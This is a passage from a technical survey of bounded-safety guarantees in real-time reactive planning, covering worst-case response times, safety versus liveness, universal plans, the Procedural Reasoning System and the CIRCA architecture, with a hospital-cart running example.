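# Bounded-safety guarantees in real-time reactive planning

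## Timely action, domain rules and what a guarantee says

Real-time reactive planning is a field of artificial intelligence that studies agents that must choose their next action while the world around them keeps changing. The agents can be robots, vehicles, computer game characters or programs that run on a language model. They can fail by choosing a bad action or by choosing a good one too late. A bounded-safety guarantee is a proof that an agent will not break any of a given set of rules, within stated limits. Researchers have sought such guarantees since the late 1980s, beginning with universal plans (stored tables with a reaction for every situation the designer foresees). Much of the later work concerns shields, components that stop unsafe actions before they take effect.

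Suppose a hospital uses a motorised cart to carry medicines along its corridors. The *state* describes whatever matters for the cart's work at one instant: its position, its speed and where people are standing. A *world model* describes which states can follow which, given the cart's actions (brake, turn), outside events (somebody steps out of a ward) and the passing of time (a rolling cart gets closer to the wall). A *domain rule* is a requirement that something must never happen, or must always hold, in the agent's field of work. The cart's rule is that it never touches a person while it is moving. Any state that breaks a domain rule is a *failure state*.

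The cart's *policy* is a function from what the agent knows to its next action. An action is *inappropriate* if it breaks a domain rule, or leads to a breach, in the state in which it takes effect. The definition uses that state because conditions may have changed since the agent chose the action.

### Planning while the world moves

A classical planner searches its world model for a whole sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Most such planners make what Musliner, Durfee and Shin call the "closed world" assumption, that the agent is the only source of change (*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, 1995). A classical planner for the cart would work out every turn from the pharmacy to the ward before the cart moved. Under this assumption, the search could take a minute without harm, because the corridor would not change in the meantime.

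A reactive planner uses the latest sensor reading to pick one next action within a short time, then repeats. For the cart, it might be little more than a rule to brake when somebody is near and otherwise follow the corridor. This takes very little computing and copes with people who move about, but it doesn't look ahead, so the cart may roll into a dead end.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both weaknesses in language-model agents in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built three games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has finished thinking, and counted time in tokens (word fragments) generated by the model. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per game step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it hit a wall because it was following a plan made for a position the snake had already left. A reactive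 agent kept up with the clock, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard. An agent that ran both kinds of reasoning side by side did better, scoring 0.58 at the highest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games.

Training seems to matter as much as design. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, contrast synchronous environments, in which nothing changes until the agent acts, with real-time ones, which apply an empty action if the agent's action isn't ready. They trained a small language model on synchronous versions of Frogger and Snake, and it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. Larger or newer models may well do better. But all the figures are average scores, and a higher average would still not show whether the agent's next move is fatal.

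### Fast enough in the worst case

A *hard deadline* is a time by which a response must be complete, or failure may follow. Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing* (1994), distinguish it from a firm deadline, after which the result is merely useless, and a soft deadline, after which the result gradually loses value.

The cart's deadline comes from physics. Suppose it rolls at one metre per second and needs half a metre to stop, and a nurse steps out 1.5 metres ahead and stands there. The brakes must engage within one second. The control program reads its scanner every 0.4 seconds, and the reading, decision and brake command together take at most 0.3 seconds. In the worst case, the nurse appears just after a reading, so the program doesn't detect her until the next one, almost 0.4 seconds later, and then takes up to 0.3 seconds to respond. The total delay is at most 0.7 seconds, which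 meets the deadline. Musliner and colleagues compute the longest delay of a reaction in the same way, by adding the interval between checks to the worst-case execution time of the check and its action.

*Worst-case execution time* is the longest that a piece of sensing, computing or acting can take. If the cart's program were replaced with a cleverer one that usually answers in 0.05 seconds but occasionally takes three seconds, the average response time would be far better, but the cart would sometimes hit the nurse. This is why Musliner and colleagues describe real-time computing as building systems that are predictably "fast enough", rather than fast. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six tasks on two processors. One schedule finishes every task by time 26 but misses one task's deadline at time 16. Another takes until time 31 but meets every deadline, so only the slower schedule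 is acceptable.

A program's worst-case execution time is hard to determine. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues report in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that the common industrial method was to run the program many times and note the longest run. This generally gives too low a figure, because nobody knows which input produces the true worst case. Engineers also cannot just add up a fixed time for each instruction, because on a modern processor the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what the processor did just before. A guarantee requires an upper bound, which analysts derive from the program's structure and a model of the hardware. This bound is usually somewhat higher than the true worst case.

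Planning by search makes timely action harder to guarantee. Musliner and colleagues point out that the longest search may take several orders of magnitude more time than the average one, so a designer who reserves enough time for it leaves the machine idle most of the time. Some planning methods have no upper bound on planning time. Cutting the reasoning off at the deadline does not solve the problem either. When Wen and colleagues did this to a model trained to reason at length, it usually produced no action.

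### Safety and liveness

Every requirement so far has been what computer scientists call a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave it the form that most later authors use.

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set P of infinite runs, where a run is a sequence of states. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. For example, once the moving cart has touched somebody, nothing it does later undoes the contact. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that lies in P. However long the cart has been delayed, it might still deliver the medicine. A finite observation can therefore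 always expose a breach of safety but never a breach of liveness, as Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) put it in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For "Reach the ward without hitting anyone", the safety property is hitting no one and the liveness property is reaching the ward.

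If the cart stays parked in a corner, it never touches anyone while moving, so it keeps its domain rule, but the patients never get their medicine. A proof of safety alone does not distinguish this cart from a useful one. Once the rules involve time, however, an idle system can also break a safety property. Musliner and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that must pick parts off a conveyor belt before the next part pushes them over the edge. "No part ever falls" is a safety property, and an idle arm breaks it. The newsletter Computer Things therefore overstates the case when it claims that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties.

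With a deadline, a missing response becomes a violation once the time runs out. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response that must come eventually is a classical liveness property, while a response that must come within a set time has many characteristics of safety. If the hospital requires the cart to deliver insulin within twenty minutes, a cart that stays parked breaks the rule at minute twenty, and anyone with a clock can detect the violation.

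Safe but useless behaviour is a practical problem. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "paralysis", in which a robot keeps evaluating two nearly equal routes and never takes a step. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), a robot turns a right angle away from an obstacle and can then drive on without a collision if it meets no second obstacle. In some surroundings, however, it can circle forever or shuttle between parallel walls. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a large pretrained model for planning. Its safety theorem still holds if the software limits how often it may call the model, but finishing the job depends on how good the model is. Separating safety from task completion in this way seems right, as long as readers don't take the safety theorem to guarantee that the job will be finished.

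### Three meanings of "bounded"

The word "bounded" turns up in this literature in three senses, and a guarantee in one of them implies nothing about the others.

The cart's 0.7 seconds was an upper bound on *response time*, the delay between a change in the world and the effect of the agent's reaction.

A bound on *steps ahead* limits how far into the future a safety check looks. The number of steps it examines is its *horizon*, H. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, write the condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. (They credit the notion of bounded safety for such game-playing agents to Giacobbe and colleagues.) Let Φ be the requirement that a state breaks no domain rule, and let a trace τ be a sequence of states from τ[0] to τ[n], where n is the horizon. Then

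τ ⊨ □≤n Φ if and only if τ[i] ⊨ Φ for every i from 0 to n.

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and the box means "always", so a trace is safe up to step n if every state from the present one to the nth satisfies Φ. If one step of the cart's model lasts a tenth of a second and n is 20, the check covers two seconds, which may be too short. If the cart is at the top of a ramp too slippery for its brakes, with a crowd at the bottom four seconds away, every state in the next two seconds satisfies Φ even though the collision is already certain.

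A bound on the *probability of failure* is for worlds in which the same action can have several outcomes. Fix the policy and the world model. Together they determine how probable each trace is from a given starting state s. For a small number ε (epsilon), the state s is ε-bounded safe if

P(τ ⊨ □≤n Φ, given τ[0] = s) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the probability that a trace stays free of failure for n steps must be at least 99%. Goodall and Belardinelli treat ε as a way to trade off safety against progress. For example, a cart that tolerated no risk might never set off in a busy corridor.

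The bound ε covers only one stretch of n steps, though, and the risk accumulates over successive stretches. If the cart starts each two-second stretch in a state that is ε-bounded safe with ε = 0.01, then after a hundred stretches, a little over three minutes, the guarantee allows a total probability of failure as high as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real risk may be much smaller.

A cart could also pass a correct check of the next fifty steps that finishes only after the cart has hit the nurse. Neither formula includes the time the check takes, so either a deadline has to be added separately or the model has to include the delay.

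### If the model holds

Every guarantee in this field is conditional. The domain rule holds, up to whatever horizon and probability are stated in the proof, if the world model covers the world's actual behavior, the agent can sense which state it is in, and its actions take effect in time.

The cart example shows how easily a guarantee's assumptions can fail. The calculation above assumed that the nurse was standing still. If she walks towards the cart at one metre per second, the gap closes at two metres per second. When the brakes engage after 0.7 seconds, only ten centimetres are left, but the cart needs fifty to stop. This happens even though the program runs as designed and the arithmetic is correct. Worn brakes or a scanner that cannot detect a glass door would also violate the proof's assumptions.

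Good papers state these conditions openly. *SCOPE* (2026), on robots that explore unknown space, proves that its path planner will reach the goal, but only during intervals when the robot's map does not change, and only if the planner has unlimited time to run. The assumed worst cases are also a weak point. Shin and Ramanathan concede that designers often estimate them from simulation and testing, and that actual values may exceed them on rare occasions. They mention a proposal to have a monitor record each such violation so that engineers can correct the estimate, but the correction would come too late to protect anyone endangered by that violation.

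Musliner and colleagues accept that their guarantees are "only as good as" the model of the environment, but they defend them by comparison with network protocols. Someone who must send vital data over a network can send it once and hope it arrives, or use a protocol that corrects all known types of error. The protocol may still meet an unknown error, but it is the better choice if resources are not a constraint. This is a fair argument for having guarantees rather than none, but it doesn't help us judge how likely unknown errors are, and these may account for most of the risk when a robot works among people.

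A guarantee can hold with certainty even if the model is inaccurate in some details, as long as the model allows for everything the world might do. It may also allow for more than that. A designer can therefore add protection by assuming the worst, but the system becomes less useful. If the model allows for anyone in the corridor to start running towards the cart, the cart will have to move very slowly.

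## Stored reaction plans and bounded reaction time, 1987–2000

In the mid-1980s, the usual way to make a machine act sensibly was classical planning, so the machine could still be searching for a plan when it had to move. David Chapman, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that extending the existing planners would help. In a 1987 remark that appears on a University of Washington lecture slide, *Combining Reactivity and Deduction*, he gave his intuition that the cases that come up in practice would not happen to be easy.

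Researchers tried two solutions. Some planned beforehand and stored the results, so the running agent only had to look up its next action. Others let the agent deliberate while it ran, but interrupted it after every small step to check whether anything had changed.

### Universal plans

Marcel Schoppers described the best-known form of the first idea in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987). Until then, engineers had programmed reactive robots by hand. Schoppers's planner produces the reactions automatically from a goal and a set of *operators*, or descriptions of actions. Each operator lists the conditions under which the agent can take the action and the changes the action makes. The result is a *universal plan*, a policy that assigns an action to every state.

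Suppose the hospital cart's goal is to be in the ward, and it has two operators. "Press the button" requires the cart to be in the corridor and the door to be shut, and it opens the door. "Drive in" requires the cart to be in the corridor and the door to be open, and it puts the cart in the ward. The planner works backwards from the goal. "Drive in" achieves the goal when the door is open, and when the door is shut, the cart must press the button first.

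| Cart | Door | Steps to the goal | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the corridor | shut | 2 | press the button |
| in the corridor | open | 1 | drive in |
| in the ward | shut or open | 0 | none, goal reached |

A classical planner would output "press the button, drive in", which fails if a porter shuts the door between the two steps. With the universal plan, the next sensor reading matches the first row again, so the cart presses the button again. Schoppers describes a universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan, where the environment's behaviour determines which part the agent executes.

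Looking up the reaction is fast. The designer can arrange the table as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the cart in the ward?" and "Is the door open?". With n yes-or-no features, the agent needs at most n questions, so the worst case is easy to calculate. Storing the table is harder, because each new feature doubles the number of states.

### The dispute over size

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg used this doubling to argue against the whole approach. He imagined an agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* on-off actuators. He assumed that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. The agent can then face 2ⁿ situations, each with 2ᵃ possible responses, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans.

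The agent has to hold its plan in some physical form, and Ginsberg took this to be a circuit of g gates with two inputs each. Such a gate can be of 16 types. The circuit has 2g + a connections to make (two into each gate and one into each actuator), and each can come from any of g + n signals. So there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of size g. If this number is smaller than the number of plans, some plans do not fit into any circuit of that size. With a single actuator, the two numbers become equal at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 sensors and 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg concluded that the circuit for a typical universal plan grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

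Ginsberg also argued that real tasks could be as bad as the typical case. In one of Schoppers's examples, a baby wanders about and knocks over the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. Ginsberg pointed out that if the baby keeps moving the same block, a person would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is. He thought it impractical to prepare for everything, but he did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

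In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions. He said the same argument would prove vision impossible, since there are exponentially many possible images. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the link between perception and action to have structure too. He added that a system with some memory can use a far smaller circuit than one that must compute everything from its current readings.

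He supported this with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg had proposed the task of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. Blockhead copied a stack in a scene of 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and its decision circuit had only 152 gates. It moved a few markers around an image of the scene. One marked the block to copy next, a second marked a loose block with the same letter, and a third marked the top block of the pile containing that loose block. If the second and third markers coincided, the loose block was free to move. Otherwise Blockhead put the top block on the table and checked again. It needed no record of the other blocks, and Chapman reports that it acted correctly in every arrangement.

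The 152 gates exclude Blockhead's visual system, which read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed for that problem. Chapman's markers are much more general, so I would not dismiss the example, but the circuit needs fewer gates partly because some of the work is done outside it.

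The saving also slows the program. Blockhead's markers move up a stack one block at a time, so a taller stack requires more marker movements before the program moves anything, and Chapman gives no upper limit on the delay.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended the tables as caches, or stores of answers worked out earlier, arguing that faster response selection justified the extra memory. He claimed a gain in average selection time, but meeting a hard deadline depends on the longest time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished pure reactive plans, which cover all situations, from caching plans, which cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. If an agent with a caching plan meets a situation the plan does not cover and calls its planner, its response time again depends on the worst case of the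 search.

### A limit on small, fast plans

Neither side had settled whether structure makes universal plans small in general. In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that structure almost certainly does not make them small for some quite simple families of planning problems.

They first tightened the definition. A universal plan is *sound* if it only selects operators that the agent can execute in the current state, and reports success exactly when the state satisfies the goal. It is *acceptance-complete* if it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state where the goal is reachable. This is a weak requirement, since there is no limit on how long the route can be. The plan's size, memory use and running time should also all be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem description (its square,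 say), rather than doubling with each new feature.

The theorem is that universal plans cannot meet all these demands for every planning problem unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy ranks classes of yes-or-no questions by difficulty. The first level includes questions such as "Is there a choice that works?", where a computer can quickly check any proposed choice. The second level includes questions such as "Is there a choice that works whatever my opponent replies?", and each further level adds another turn. A collapse to the second level would mean that questions with any fixed number of turns are no harder than questions with two. Most complexity theorists believe that no such collapse occurs, but nobody has proved it.

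The proof uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a formula, made up of clauses such as "x or not y or z", comes out true. Jonsson and Bäckström turn this into a planning problem. Some operators set the variables, others tick off a clause once a variable satisfies it, and the goal is to have every possible clause ticked. In the initial state, all the clauses that do not occur in the formula are already ticked. The formula therefore affects only the initial state, and one universal plan serves all formulas with n variables. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n steps. If the universal plan were small, fast and acceptance-complete, a computer could solve 3SAT quickly by running the plan for that many steps and checking whether it reports success. Karp and Lipton had shown in 1982 that the hierarchy collapses if a small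 stored aid for each n makes such problems easy.

A complete universal plan is easy to build if one gives up either demand. A full table takes exponential space, but the agent can read it quickly. A planner that computes a shortest plan afresh in every state and outputs only its first step needs little space but may take exponential time. The plans must be shortest plans, because otherwise the agent may never reach its goal. Suppose the cart has a lamp that doesn't matter for its task, and the planner produces "lamp off, drive in" when the lamp is on and "lamp on, drive in" when it is off. Either plan would work if the cart carried it out in full, but a cart that takes only the first step and then replans will switch its lamp on and off forever. Jonsson and Bäckström give an abstract example of this problem.

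Chapman's point about structure still holds for particular tasks. Where a computer can find shortest plans in polynomial time, a small and fast universal plan exists. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, the later journal version, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström also showed that plans which make some random choices can be small, fast and, in a suitably revised sense, complete for a restricted class of problems that is still very hard in the worst case. In their experiments, such a planner was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than a well-known deterministic planner, and no single feature of a domain predicted which.

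The theorem concerns reaching goals, which is a liveness requirement, so it does not rule out a small safety policy that only avoids failure states. A rule such as "brake if anyone is near" needs very few gates. However, a universal plan that is sound in Jonsson and Bäckström's sense may still be dangerous. Soundness guarantees that the cart can execute "drive in" when the door is open, but not that the doorway is empty. Their definition of completeness also counts only changes made by the agent's own operators, although Schoppers had designed universal plans for worlds that also change in other ways.

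### The Procedural Reasoning System

Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and François Félix Ingrand, at the research institute SRI International, took the second option. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) does not store a reaction for every state. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) used the approach to control a mobile robot through explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Later work applied it to faults on NASA's space shuttle.

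Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, describe a system with four components. A database holds the system's current beliefs, such as the position of a valve. The other components are a set of current goals, a library of procedures, and an *intention structure*, which holds the procedures the system has adopted and is partway through. Each procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when it applies, and a body, which lists subgoals such as "valve closed" rather than fixed commands. The system can therefore choose how to achieve each subgoal when it reaches it.

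The interpreter, the program that runs all this, repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes in new facts, goals and messages.
2. It compares them with the invocation conditions and collects the procedures that apply.
3. It records this collection as a new fact. That fact may trigger *metalevel* procedures, whose job is to choose among other procedures. The interpreter repeats the matching until nothing new applies.
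4. It picks one procedure from the last group it found, at random if there are several, and adds it to the intention structure.
5. It executes one step of one intention, which may be an action, a new subgoal or a new belief.

Then the cycle starts again. A metalevel procedure can be as elaborate as its designer likes, but it also runs one step at a time, so the interpreter checks for new events during a long deliberation. According to Ingrand and Georgeff's *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (1990), most rival systems of the time either did not deliberate at all, deliberated on every cycle however little time there was, or deliberated in a separate module without a time limit.

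PRS also limits how much it has to deliberate. Once it has chosen a way to achieve a goal, it normally keeps to that choice until the attempt fails, even if a better option appears. This saves time but misses some opportunities. A metalevel procedure can make PRS reconsider its choice.

### The bound on reaction time

Ingrand and Georgeff distinguish reaction from response. The system has *reacted* to an event when it has noticed the event and found the procedures that apply. It has *responded* when those procedures have finished. They derive an upper bound for reaction from three quantities:

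- p, the longest time that any primitive action takes
- n, the largest number of events that can occur in a unit of time
- t, the longest time the interpreter needs to find the procedures that apply to one event

In the worst case, an event arrives just as an action begins. The interpreter has to wait for up to p, and then match every event that has come in. If the whole delay is ΔR and y events occur during it, then

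ΔR = p + y·t, with y = n·ΔR.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives ΔR(1 − n·t) = p, and therefore

ΔR = p / (1 − n·t), provided that t < 1/n.

The condition means the interpreter must be able to match events faster than they arrive. Suppose actions take up to one second and matching an event takes up to 0.05 seconds. The bound is then two seconds at ten events a second and ten seconds at eighteen, and there is no bound at twenty or more.

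A finite t exists because the library is finite and matching only compares patterns and evaluates simple logical conditions, with no open-ended deduction. The designer controls p by dividing actions into smaller ones.

The formula assumes that events arrive evenly, which is a weakness. If actions take at most 0.1 seconds and there are at most ten events a second, the formula gives a bound of 0.2 seconds. But if all ten events arrive together, matching them takes 0.5 seconds, and waiting for the current action to finish brings the total to 0.6 seconds. A bound still exists, but it is larger than the one the formula gives. Bursts are quite likely in practice, since one broken part can set off several alarms at once.

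Ingrand and Georgeff acknowledge that response time has no general bound, because a metalevel procedure may take arbitrarily long to decide. They propose either requiring every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time or using a special scheduling procedure, with its own time limit, that can interrupt the others and start the best available reaction. In either case, the designer has to prove the bound for the particular application.

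### Trials on the space shuttle's thrusters

The shuttle's Reaction Control System controlled which way the shuttle pointed, using a set of small jets with their tanks, valves and pressure regulators. At least four controllers monitored it on a normal mission. Georgeff and Ingrand encoded many of NASA's written malfunction procedures in one copy of PRS and used a second copy to handle the sensors and valve switches. They tested the pair on a simulator.

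Ingrand and Georgeff report a run on a Sun workstation that lasted about six minutes and involved a failed pressure sensor, a failed regulator and a leak. Neither of the two component reaction delays they discuss exceeded one second. They judged that the same machine could run the application at three times real speed. The system could detect and recover from most possible malfunctions, and mission controllers found that it carried out its procedures much faster than a person could. Response times were hard to interpret because many procedures deliberately wait for events such as an astronaut flipping a switch.

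These measured results are good for 1990, but the longest delay in a six-minute run does not establish a worst-case execution time, and Ingrand and Georgeff do not derive values of n and t for the shuttle. Georgeff and Ingrand wrote that critical research problems remained before the system would be reliable enough for actual space operations.

One of their test cases shows how a prompt reaction can be wrong. A pressure sensor on a tank sticks at 170 psi (pounds per square inch) and sets off a low-pressure alarm, while a second sensor on the same tank correctly reads 245. The copy of PRS that handles the sensors must then find out which one is faulty and also answer a request for the tank's pressure. If it answers first, it averages the two readings and reports an incorrect 207 psi. The designers prevented this by marking the sensor check as a "safety handler" and writing a metalevel procedure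 that puts safety handlers first, although the bound on reaction time holds with or without that procedure.

The bound also does not establish that the reaction comes soon enough. The quantities p, n and t describe the program and the rate of events, but not how long a tank can withstand excess pressure. The hospital cart had to engage its brakes within one second of the nurse stepping out. With actions of up to one second, as in the shuttle application, that whole second could pass before PRS detected her. Shorter actions would help, but a designer needs deadlines derived from a world model to know how short they must be. Starting in 1993, Musliner, Durfee and Shin set out to provide such deadlines with an architecture called CIRCA.

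## Planning reactions that meet deadlines: the CIRCA architecture, from 1993

David Musliner developed the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA) for his doctorate at the University of Michigan, under Kang Shin, who brought methods from real-time computing, and Edmund Durfee, who worked on planning. Musliner and colleagues describe two ways to combine these fields. A system can try to be "intelligent in real-time", meaning that its reasoning has to meet the deadlines, or "intelligent about real-time", meaning that it reasons about the deadlines at its own pace and leaves a simpler program to meet them. The Procedural Reasoning System took the first approach, and CIRCA takes the second.

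### A slow planner and a simple executive

The running example is a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box and must not let any part fall off the belt. The parts come in several shapes, and each shape must be packed differently. When an emergency light comes on, the arm has 30 seconds to push a button beside the light.

CIRCA divides the work among three programs. The AI subsystem plans the reactions, the scheduler tries to fit them into a repeating timetable, and the real-time subsystem runs that timetable on a separate processor and does nothing else. The real-time subsystem's messages to the AI subsystem also have fixed places in the timetable, so they cannot delay a reaction.

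Suppose a triangular part arrives and the arm has no method for packing triangles. The current plan makes the arm stack the part on a nearby table and notify the planner. The planner may take a second or an hour to work out a new plan, but the old plan keeps running, so parts don't fall and the arm still responds to the light. When the new plan is ready, the real-time subsystem switches to it, but only in a state that the new plan also covers. A mobile robot might have separate plans for a corridor, a doorway and the room beyond, and would halt before each switch.

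This arrangement works only if every plan can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Musliner and colleagues therefore separate *control-level goals*, which correspond to domain rules with hard deadlines, from *task-level goals*, which the agent pursues when it can. Catching parts is a control-level goal, and packing them neatly is a task-level goal. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part to the box, the arm may stop packing and leave the part on the table.

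### Test-action pairs

A plan in CIRCA is a loop of *test-action pairs*. Each pair consists of a test on the sensor readings and an action to take if the test succeeds. It also includes the worst-case execution time of both and a maximum period, which is the longest time that may pass between one run of the pair and the next.

One test-action pair in the robot arm's plan checks whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, places it in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds. The planner calculated that the pair must run at least every 11.2 seconds for the arm to finish with one part before the next arrives. If the test fails, the real-time subsystem can use the time reserved for the action to run reactions that have no guarantee.

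As with the hospital cart's brakes, a reaction takes effect after at most P + C, where P is the period and C is the worst-case execution time.

### The world model

The user describes the domain to CIRCA in short rules, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and changes that follow. The rules are of three kinds. An *event transition* is something that the outside world may do at any instant. A *temporal transition* is a change that comes about because time passes while some process continues. An *action transition* is something the agent does. Three of the arm's rules deal with the emergency light:

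| Rule | Kind | Condition | Result | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| emergency alert | event | light off | light on | at once | may never happen |
| emergency failure | temporal | light on | failure | after 30 s | may never happen |
| push button | action | arm and gripper free | light off | after the shortest execution time | after P + 3.5 s |

The planner uses such rules to generate a finite set of states, plus one failure state that stands for every breach of a domain rule. A process under way, such as the arm's movement towards the box, appears as a feature of the state, so the model needs a transition only when the arm arrives, not for each passing moment.

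The model is worst-case and contains no probabilities, so the plan has to handle every possible event. Events take no time, so several can happen at the same instant, in any order. The Procedural Reasoning System's bound on reaction time did not cover this case, because its formula assumed that events arrive evenly.

Events and temporal transitions may also never happen, so the planner cannot rely on them. For example, it cannot plan to ignore the light in the hope that someone will switch it off. For the same reason, pushing the button has to be a single action that is certain to finish, rather than a process that the arm starts and then waits for.

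### From safe to safely controlled

The proof of safety uses three definitions, each stricter than the one before. A set of states is *event-closed* if no event leads out of the set. It is *safe* if, in addition, no event leads to failure. It is *safely controlled* if it is safe and no temporal transition leads to failure or out of the set.

The word "safe" is a little misleading here, because the passing of time can still cause a failure in a safe set, as it does 30 seconds after the light comes on. The definition guarantees that the agent always has some time to react. The planner uses that time by choosing actions that turn a safe set into a safely controlled one.

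It does this through *preemption*. Suppose an action and a temporal transition both start from the same state. The action preempts the temporal transition if

longest delay of the action < shortest delay of the temporal transition.

The action then always comes first, so the temporal transition can never happen from that state, and the planner deletes it from the model. The planner also deletes any state left with no transitions leading into it, unless the agent might start there, along with every transition out of that state. If no path to the failure state remains, the plan is safe. The world starts inside the set and no remaining transition leads out of it, so the world stays there however long the plan runs.

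This guarantee has no time horizon, and it depends on a bound on response time. Events have a minimum delay of zero, so no action can preempt them. If an event can cause a failure directly, no plan can prevent that failure.

When the arm is idle and its gripper is empty, it can respond to the emergency light by pushing the button in at most 3.5 seconds. Preemption therefore requires P + 3.5 < 30, where P is the period between checks in seconds. Ignoring the short time for the test, P must be below 26.5. If the arm checks the light every 26 seconds and the light comes on just after a check, the arm will push the button within 29.5 seconds, which meets the deadline. Checking every second would not strengthen the proof.

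Things are tighter if the arm is carrying a part. It must first halt, then put the part on the table, and only then push the button. Neither of the first two actions turns off the light, so the original 30 seconds keep running. With periods P₁, P₂, P₃ and worst-case execution times C₁, C₂, C₃ for the three pairs, the condition becomes

P₁ + P₂ + P₃ < 30 − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃).

Suppose halting takes half a second and putting down the part takes 2.5 seconds. The three execution times add up to 6.5 seconds, which leaves just under 23.5 seconds for the three periods together.

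The planner still has to divide this time. Musliner and colleagues first tried giving each pair a share in proportion to its execution time, which would require the pair that halts the arm to run every 1.8 seconds. But the real-time subsystem runs one pair at a time without interruption, and pushing the button takes 3.5 seconds, so a single push would make the next halt late. They therefore give every pair a share at least as long as the longest pair's execution time, then divide the rest among the pairs. The resulting periods are just under 4.5, 8.5 and 10.5 seconds. The loop "halt, put down, halt, push" takes at most seven seconds and satisfies all three, leaving some time for the pairs that handle the conveyor.

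When the light comes on, a plan might repeatedly halt and restart the arm until the 30 seconds run out, even though each step looks prompt. The real-time subsystem doesn't record how many times it has repeated this loop, so the planner rejects any plan in which actions alone lead back to an earlier state.

### Building the plan

Ginsberg had objected to universal plans because the number of situations doubles with each new feature. CIRCA's world model grows in the same way. The planner reduces the work by choosing actions while it generates the states, since each action makes some states unreachable. Musliner and colleagues call the resulting plans "partial Universal Plans" because they cover only the states that can occur.

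The search goes as follows:

1. Take a state from a stack, which at first holds the possible starting states. Skip it if earlier choices have made it unreachable.
2. Apply every event and temporal transition that fits this state, and put any new states on the stack.
3. List the acceptable actions. If time can lead to failure from here, only actions quick enough to preempt the failure are acceptable. Otherwise doing nothing is acceptable too.
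4. Look a few steps ahead and choose the action with the best prospects. A breach of one control-level goal counts as worse than missing all the task-level goals. Keep the other actions in reserve.
5. If no acceptable action remains, or if the choice creates a loop of actions, go back to the latest choice and try the next alternative.

When the stack is empty, no failure state is reachable. If the plan doesn't make all the task-level goals possible, the planner stores it and keeps looking for a better one. It can stop at any time and use the best plan it has found so far.

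The planner then shortens the tests. In the arm's plan, pushing the button was the right action in four states, each with eleven features. Checking all eleven would take too long. ID3, a standard learning program that Schoppers had suggested for the purpose, found that it was enough to check that the light is on and the gripper is empty. Many other states also pass this test, but none of them is reachable under the plan.

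Finally, the planner picks sensors for the tests, sets the periods and sends everything to the scheduler. If a test is too slow, or the scheduler finds no timetable, the search resumes with different choices.

One version of the robot-arm problem has more than 5,100 possible states. The planner examined 330 of them, and under the final plan the world could reach only 158. Musliner and colleagues thought this was reasonable for a problem with eleven features. The saving is large, but it comes from one small domain, and the number of reachable states can still grow exponentially. Even so, a slow search does not endanger the arm, because the previous plan is still running.

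In 1997, Musliner's group at Honeywell changed the method so that the planner starts with almost no detail. *The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) calls this *dynamic abstraction planning*. For the emergency light, the planner might begin with only a failure state and two others, "light on" and "light off". It cannot plan to push the button in "light on", because that state doesn't specify whether the gripper is empty. So it splits that state in two, according to what the gripper holds, and leaves "light off" whole. The plan stays small because each detail appears only where it affects a choice, and the safety argument is as strict as before.

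### Right when sensed, wrong when executed

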